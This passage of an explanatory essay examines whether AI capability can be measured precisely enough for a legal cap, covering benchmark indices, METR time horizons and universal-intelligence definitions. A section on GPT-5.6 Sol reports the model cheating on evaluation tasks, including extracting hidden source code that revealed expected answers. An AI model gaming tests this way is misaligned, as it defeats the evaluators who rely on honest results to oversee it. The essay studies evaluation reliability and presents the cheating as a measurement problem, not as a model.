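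For a cap, achievement may be as important as intelligence. A model that has learned how to break into computer networks is dangerous even if it could never have worked out the methods itself. But an achievement score is weak evidence about tasks that nobody has trained or tested the model on, and a cap on general ability is supposed to cover those tasks too.

### Ability or resources

The most serious objection to the general factor is that it may only reflect differences in the size and training of the models being compared. If children aged five to fifteen take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test, their scores will correlate strongly even if talent for words has nothing to do with talent for numbers, because older children do better on both. Similarly, some language models have a hundred times as many parameters as others, and newer models usually have more training computation, better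 data and better training methods. All of these improve performance on nearly every benchmark. A strong common factor would therefore appear even if mathematics, programming and reading were completely separate abilities inside a model, as long as each improved with size and better training.

Differences in model size alone can produce a large correlation between benchmarks. If size explained half of the variance on each of two benchmarks, and nothing else connected them, they would still correlate at 0.5, about as strongly as human mental tests do. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. The relation was steep up to about 10 billion parameters and weaker beyond that.

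Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of size. He took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, from logic puzzles to recognising sarcasm, and fitted a curve for each task to predict a model's score from its number of parameters. He then correlated the prediction errors across tasks, to see whether a model that did better than its size suggested on one task also did so on the others. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the common factor, but much of it remains. The remainder might still reflect resources, since a model with few parameters can be trained on an unusually large amount of text.

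Developers of the strongest models seldom publish parameter counts, so Zhu (2026) used release dates instead in *One Capability or Many?*. The data came from a public leaderboard with results for 421 model configurations on twelve benchmarks (one model can appear several times, at different settings for how long it reasons). The main results come from the 96 configurations that had all twelve scores. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor.

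After Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%. He had decided in advance that a fall of 15 points would count as substantial, and he reported that the result did not reach that threshold. The 0.1-point shortfall is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24 points. Correcting for release date also removes real progress in ability, along with everything else that changed over time.

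A general score may still predict performance on new tasks, whatever its cause. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its results from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, release timing and scale explained 46% of the variance. The plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77%, so it contains a good deal of information that release timing and scale don't. Using three factors raised the figure to 81%, which suggests that a single number leaves out some information, though the advantage disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. The first factor alone explained only 11%, probably because his method had divided the general ability among three overlapping factors.

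This is good evidence that an average of benchmarks predicts other benchmarks, but weaker evidence that it predicts anything else. The hidden benchmark usually closely resembled some of the other eleven, and Zhu did not compare any of the scores with performance in real jobs. The models also came from companies that wanted high scores on every benchmark. Under a cap, a company would benefit from a model that did badly on the listed benchmarks but well on its customers' work, and the old correlations might not hold for such a model.

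Another difficulty arises near the top of the range, where a cap would apply. Models of similar age and cost differ less in resources, and their individual strengths matter more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives an example from November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 65.5% to 61.2% on a programming benchmark but lost 41.4% to 53.9% on a business workflow benchmark. Which model has more general ability depends on how much weight each benchmark gets.

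### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a general score that combines 41 benchmarks, according to the *Overview* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded that paper and helped write it, but Epoch has full rights over the index. A regulator might want an index that received no funding from a company whose models it ranks.

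A plain average would be unfair to a model that had taken only hard tests. The ECI avoids this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model must gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Steep benchmarks separate similar models well, but only over a narrow range of capability.

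Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model took an easy and a medium test, while a new model took the medium test and a hard one. All three tests have a slope of 0.1, and the medium test has a difficulty of 140. The old model scored 27% on the medium test, which puts its capability at about 130, and the new model scored 73%, which puts its capability at about 150. If the new model then scores 50% on the hard test, that test's difficulty must be 150, and the old model should score about 12% on it. The method can therefore compare the two models across the full range of difficulty, even though they had only one test in common. In practice, Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

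The formula fixes only relative positions, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also publishes 90% intervals. Successive editions of the index give these values:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
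| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost 5 points wide, or about four months of progress at that rate. A cap of 145 would have fallen inside that interval. Calculating the interval also requires assuming that the formula is right and that the benchmarks measure what they should, so the real uncertainty is larger.

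### Scores that change after the test

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's score may shift slightly when results for other models or benchmarks come in, because Epoch fits all the data together. Even a small shift can move a model across a legal cap. Epoch published a score of 142.3 for o1 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. With a cap at 142.5, o1 would have been legal under the first edition and illegal under the second, although nobody had changed the model.

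Such shifts affect the strongest models more than most, because those models lie far beyond the two fixed points. In an invented example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 1.0 on Epoch's underlying scale, GPT-5 at 3.0 and a new model at 4.7. One underlying unit is then worth 10 ECI points, and the new model scores 167. If fresh results lower the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.9, one unit becomes worth about 10.5 points, and the new model rises to 169 even though its own results haven't changed.

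Epoch also says it may revisit the two fixed points. It has already changed the whole scale once; GPT-5 originally scored 2.7 on the index. Such a change is harmless if the legal limit is converted in the same way, as speed limits are when a country switches from miles to kilometres.

A change in the benchmarks themselves is harder to handle. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July 2026 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In September, two days after introducing a new version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 53 and described this as 6 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol now had 47. A cap at 55 would have banned GPT-5.6 Sol in July and allowed its stronger successor in September.

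The company's page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 57 at the model's highest reasoning setting and 43 at its lowest. So a cap must also specify the setting, presumably the highest one users can choose.

A regulator could freeze the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes and place new models on that fixed scale. Past scores would then stay the same, at least until the frozen benchmarks became too easy. The regulator could instead define the limit by a reference model, such as "no more capable than GPT-5", and test each new model alongside it. The limit would then move with the scale, but adding a benchmark could still reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

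Companies can't simply substitute their own versions of the index for Epoch's. Anthropic built one with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because few results connect the internal data to the public data, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

### Whether general capability has a scale

Epoch regards the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the distances between scores depend on the choice of the S-shaped curve in Epoch's formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that curve counts an improvement from 27% to 50% as one unit of capability and one from 50% to 88% as two. Other curves can fit the same results equally well and would give different distances.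 If each benchmark may have a curve of its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

The general score would have equal units if all benchmarks had the same slope. One extra unit of capability would then multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on every question. Psychologists call a model with equal slopes a Rasch model. But the units would measure success at answering benchmark questions. Going from even odds to odds of 1,000 to 1 on a set of programming problems doesn't make a model a thousand times better at programming, and nobody knows how to convert that change in odds into a change in programming ability.

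The essay adds that benchmarks and models develop together. Researchers design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, and after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, they published many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. These tests separate similar models more sharply than older tests do, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, which may partly explain the faster rise of the ECI since 2024. Epoch found the same acceleration in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in the length of tasks that models can complete, but not in WeirdML, a single older-style test with a shallow slope. The essay calls its evidence far from conclusive, which seems fair, because reasoning models were much better at what the new tests measured.

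The argument is strong against any rule that limits the pace of progress, such as a limit of 7 ECI points a year, half the current rate. It applies much less to a fixed limit on the score, which depends only on the order of the models, as with IQ.

Even the order of the models can depend on the index. The Decoder reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 61, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The order was reversed on the ECI, where Sol was ahead of Fable 5 at 161, and Opus 5 had 159. These gaps are small and may be mostly measurement error, but a cap set between the first and third models would have banned Opus 5 under the Artificial Analysis index and Sol under the ECI.

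Specialised models are a bigger problem for a cap. Epoch acknowledges that a model may be very capable in its field and still get a low ECI. As with perplexity, a model that is dangerous in one field could stay below the limit, so a cap on the ECI would need separate limits for the most dangerous abilities.

### Faults in the benchmarks

A combined score carries over the errors of the benchmarks it is computed from. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were said to measure, and 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in model comparisons.

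Some benchmarks mark right answers as wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath also had errors, and the corrected version Epoch published in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

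Faulty questions matter most for the best models, because a weak model would have failed many of them anyway. Suppose that 10% of the questions on a benchmark have wrong answer keys. A model that answers every question correctly then scores 90%, which the formula, with a slope of 0.1, converts to a general score 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If only 5% of the keys are wrong, the same model scores 95%, and its general score is 29 points above. Combining many benchmarks reduces the error, and the fitting procedure can compensate for some of it, but the remaining error makes strong models look weaker than they are, so a dangerous model could be wrongly judged to be under the cap.

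Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems during training. When a test rejects correct solutions, a model that passes may have memorised the official answer. Researchers can look for contamination by rewording questions, but Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrases or new names in arithmetic problems changed scores drastically. A drop after rewording might therefore also mean that the model is easily confused.

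Epoch runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which helps guard against companies publishing only their best results. It acknowledges that developers can still train for particular benchmarks, in which case the index will overestimate their models' capabilities. Contamination may distort the ranking of models less than the measured gaps between them. Zhu mentions an index of AI prices based on benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998) but changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

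Benchmarks also stop being useful when models score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 88% on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then claimed 98% for the model of that name, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skills. By Epoch's formula, a model with an ECI of 161 should score about 96% on ARC-AGI and one with an ECI of 167 about 99%, so a few faulty questions could hide the difference.

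Combining benchmarks is meant to solve this problem by letting harder tests take over from saturated ones. But Epoch scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%. A model far better than its predecessors could exceed 90% on almost every benchmark and so have no ECI. Epoch would have to add harder benchmarks and refit the index before anyone could apply a cap to the model.

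## The length of task a model can complete

A score of 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index is hard to interpret without studying the index. METR, the nonprofit that estimated the speed-up of research at Anthropic, reports capability in hours instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

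### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, from questions that take a person a few seconds to projects of about 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one of them, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, which takes a human programmer about eight hours.

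To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For example, times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours rather than five.

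Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The last step is to fit a curve of success against the logarithm of human time, for which METR (2026) gives this formula:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same S-shape as Epoch's, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. METR looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It can then read off the length for any other success rate, such as 80%:

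80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80% success. Those values imply a slope of about 0.6, so the curve predicts 81% success on one-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks.

A cap would have to specify the success rate, because the choice affects how far apart two models appear. GPT-5.2 has a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours, about half that of Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon of 66 minutes is almost the same as Opus 4.6's. A regulator worried about misuse might prefer a 20% horizon, since an attacker can keep trying. But the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit both of its ends separately. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, points out in a note for METR (2026) that better performance on tasks near a model's 20% horizon can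 lower its 80% horizon.

### Why hours appeal to a regulator

Lawmakers can debate whether to allow an AI system that does a week of a programmer's work on its own, and voters can follow the debate. That would be hard if the cap were stated as a log-perplexity of 0.70. Human time also gives the scale a reference point outside the AI industry. METR fits each model's curve independently, so a new model's results can't change an old model's score, which can happen on Epoch's index.

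A horizon of eight hours refers to how long the tasks take people. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for a day. The people METR timed were new to the project, so they were more like new hires or freelancers than staff who know the code.

METR originally gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The 50% is an average over tasks on which the model's reliability varies widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore be completely reliable at a particular dangerous task that is longer than its horizon.

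### How much the number moves

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. The software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so the data mainly determine the left side of its curve, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizon for Opus 4.6 dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12.

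Changing the tasks had an even larger effect. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a smaller part to new testing software.

The data are weakest at the top of the range, where a cap would apply. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and estimated the other 26. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could take four. The longest tasks are also probably shorter than listed, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

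METR's March analysis also shows how much the result for Opus 4.6 depends on reasonable choices by the analyst:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

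METR warns that the adjustment for noise is very uncertain. All five values lie within the published 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

The second row of the table is a problem for any legal use of the measure, because the horizon falls when the model does better. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails a very easy task, and the formula can fit such failures only by making the whole curve shallower. Without them, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. A developer could therefore move a model further below a cap by fixing its failures on easy tasks.

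A single long task can also change the result. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the original figure for Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours. His colleague David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

The trend over time is much more stable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the human times, reports that taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if every task were really half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would be halved and the rate of growth would stay the same.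 But these errors would affect a cap on the horizon itself, which might then permit a model that it should ban or ban one that it should permit.

### The error in months of progress

In May 2026, METR published an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is about 6.5 times the lower end, a difference of about 2.7 doublings. Horizons have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the interval covers about eleven months of progress.

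The test's estimate for Mythos Preview ranges from 8.5 to 55 hours. At the rate METR found for models since 2024, with task length doubling every 89 days, models would take eight months to go from the low end of that range to the high end. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would take nineteen. The same calculation for Opus 4.6's range gives about fourteen months at four months per doubling. If lawmakers had set a cap anywhere between 8.5 and 55 hours, the test alone could not have shown whether Mythos Preview was legal.

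The interval is so wide because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. In its report for February, METR (2026) already described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, and it now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR can't tell from the data at what task length the model's success rate drops to one half.

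Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to time people doing them. METR pays these people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on such work, since many would have to quit their jobs.

Comparing two models directly is somewhat more precise because they tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so part of the error cancels out. This favours defining a limit relative to a reference model. Kwa still sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

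### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

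| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is 4.6 doublings, or some eighteen months of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview under the usual rule. It would have been far ahead of both under either of the other rules.

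METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is sensible for testing whether the model did the work. Under a cap it would create a loophole, because a model that cheats whenever a task is difficult would score lower than an equally capable model that doesn't. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it may not be able to do, although lawmakers might also want to limit a model's skill at breaking into hidden files. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so whoever writes the test has some influence over the score.

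METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research. An adviser can reason like this, but a regulator would find it hard to ban a product based on a number that the testers themselves didn't trust. The evaluation also wasn't fully independent. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says the public should not treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

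### Whether hours measure difficulty

METR keeps most of its tasks private but publishes its results and analysis code, so outsiders can check the statistics but can't repeat most of the tests. The most thorough check so far is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), in which two Berkeley statisticians reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks.

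They propose five questions for deciding whether a horizon measures what people take it to measure:

1. Are the tasks representative of real tasks?
2. Can one number for a task's difficulty and one for a system's capability describe the results well?
3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and has someone measured it well?
4. Does human time predict which tasks an AI system will solve?
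5. Does an equal difference between horizons mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?

Nguyen and Fithian assume the answer to the first three questions is yes, and test the other two. The third assumption is generous, since experts set the times for 29% of the tasks and nobody measured those times reliably.

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that never turns downward. In one version, they also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. To test whether these changes improved predictions, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted the results on the fifth. Both versions predicted better than the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures.

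Overall, the time a task takes people was a good predictor of its difficulty for AI. But between about two and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with task length. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that doubling the horizon doesn't represent a fixed gain in ability.

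This barely changes the scores of today's best models, because the straight line and the flexible curves nearly agree for them. The large corrections are for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the corrected values fall outside METR's original intervals. The finding matters for future models because nobody knows what the curve looks like beyond 30 hours. If it has another flat stretch there, a small improvement could move a model's horizon from one week to two months, and a cap at one month would then separate two models of almost equal ability.

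Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a capability score for each system without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), more closely than the pair's own improved horizons did. METR's figures may therefore rank systems' software ability well but express it in a somewhat misleading unit. A regulator could base a cap on such a ranking, but it would lack the plain meaning that made hours attractive.

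Repeated runs of the same task help less than independent runs would, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Every run had the same outcome in 83% of system-task pairs, compared with the about 60% expected if runs were independent. A more precise horizon therefore requires more tasks rather than more attempts at the same ones.

Analysts disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons are too high or too low. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too high because they describe tasks of typical difficulty. Suppose a model always fails the hardest quarter of one-hour tasks. It can't succeed on more than 75% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon must be shorter than an hour, even if it handles a typical one easily. In METR's own March analysis, alternative curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models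 by up to 100%, suggesting that the original values were too low.

### Software tasks and general ability

Horizons rise and fall with other measures of capability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's index. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's trend. But this correlation, like the general factor, may only reflect the greater resources behind newer models.

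The absolute lengths of these horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models interpret images poorly. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A model with a horizon of ten hours in software might have a horizon of only six to 15 minutes for work on a screen, so a legal limit of "ten hours" would be meaningless without a list of tasks.

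In some fields, human time isn't a useful guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian mention earlier studies that found only a weak relation between human time and AI success in understanding videos and across a broad range of paid work. Kwa reports that in freelance programming, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model could do it, though he doesn't know why.

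Results are also lower on real software work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

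Naam calculates from such data that AI systems reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap depends on whose working speed is used to measure task length, because an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster than the programmers METR timed. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark would still overstate the length of real tasks the systems can complete more than threefold.

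METR has started to test models on less tidy work. On 20 November 2026, it published new evaluations of skills that matter for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to grow exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

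If lawmakers mainly fear AI that automates AI research, the narrowness of the original tasks matters less, since software and machine learning are a large part of that research. A cap would also need to cover judgement, or it could ban a model that programs quickly but has no useful research ideas. But no program can mark a research idea as a pass or a fail, so METR's own employees had to score the evaluations that the models designed. A legal test of this kind would need evidence that a different panel would reach the same verdict.

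## Tests built from a definition of intelligence

Some researchers first define intelligence and then derive a test from the definition. Perplexity, benchmark indices and time horizons are instead based on material that researchers could collect, such as text or programming tasks, and do not define intelligence. Starting from a definition is attractive for a capability cap because lawmakers could say what they are limiting before anyone argues about individual questions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind, define intelligence as success in many different environments. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines it as efficiency in learning new skills.

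### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter surveyed about 70 informal definitions and condensed them into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns that phrase into a formula. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. A cleverer agent would keep count and switch to guessing two if the coins heavily favoured heads.

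The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is a weighted sum of its success in all environments:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

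Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will continue with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward the same preference. (Perplexity applies a related idea in practice by measuring how briefly a model can describe a text.) *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for measurement.

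In principle the formula applies to any agent, because it refers only to actions and rewards, not to language, senses or what happens inside the agent. Unlike an IQ score, the result doesn't depend on who else takes the test. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would do much better than some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from human senses.

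Even if someone could calculate Υ, a cap on it would not limit most specific dangers. An environment that realistically simulates a hospital's computer network would need a very long program, so its weight in Υ would be almost zero. A model could therefore learn to break into such networks without much change in its universal intelligence.

### The choice of reference machine

Nobody can calculate Υ, partly because it covers infinitely many environments. It also depends on the shortest program that produces each environment, and finding that program would mean running all the shorter ones and checking their output. Some of them never finish, and no general procedure can identify all of those in advance (the halting problem). Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition to that of a random sequence, which helps people build better tests for randomness even though nobody can check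 a sequence for every possible pattern. That is reasonable for research, but a regulator setting a cap has to produce a number.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Mathematicians specify the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But complexity is an exponent in the formula for an environment's weight, so a 50-bit translator can change the weight by a factor of 2^50, or about a quadrillion.

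*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In one environment, everything depends on the first action: one choice leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to none at all. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so an agent that happens to make the right first choice scores above 0.999 and one that doesn't scores below 0.001, regardless of how either would do elsewhere. More generally, Leike and Hutter prove that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, gets close to the top score on some reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, gets close to the bottom score on others.

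These machines are deliberately perverse, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly capable agents. But nobody has found a mathematical criterion for which machines are natural. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then people could dispute the standard. A company near a cap could propose a reference machine on which its model scores lower, and the regulator would have no theoretical grounds for preferring another.

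### Practical versions

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) replaced the infinite sum with a random sample. Their software generates random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight basic symbols, and treats each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so the scores need no separate weighting. The software discards programs that take more than 1,000 steps to respond, runs the agent in the rest and averages its rewards. It also reverses the rewards in half of the environments, so that random actions earn an average of zero.

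This solves the problem of calculation, and testers can reduce the random error by drawing more programs. They still have to choose a programming language, and that choice affects which environments are common. Lisp handles lists easily, so environments made of lists would be more common in it, whereas Prolog would favour environments with logical rules and BF favours small abstract puzzles. Legg and Veness point out that a reference machine resembling the real world would give each challenge roughly the weight it has in life, which is what a regulator would want, but would be far harder to build.

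Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed an "anytime" test. It is meant to work for any system, however clever or fast, and to give an estimate whenever testers stop it, with the estimate improving the longer the test runs. To make this feasible, the test adapts its difficulty to the agent. The environments must also react quickly and be balanced, so that an agent can't do well by acting at random, and complex environments count for more than they do in Υ. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe dislike the phrase "machine IQ" because an IQ score places someone within a population of the same species at the same stage of development, and machines have no species.

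### The same test for people and a simple program

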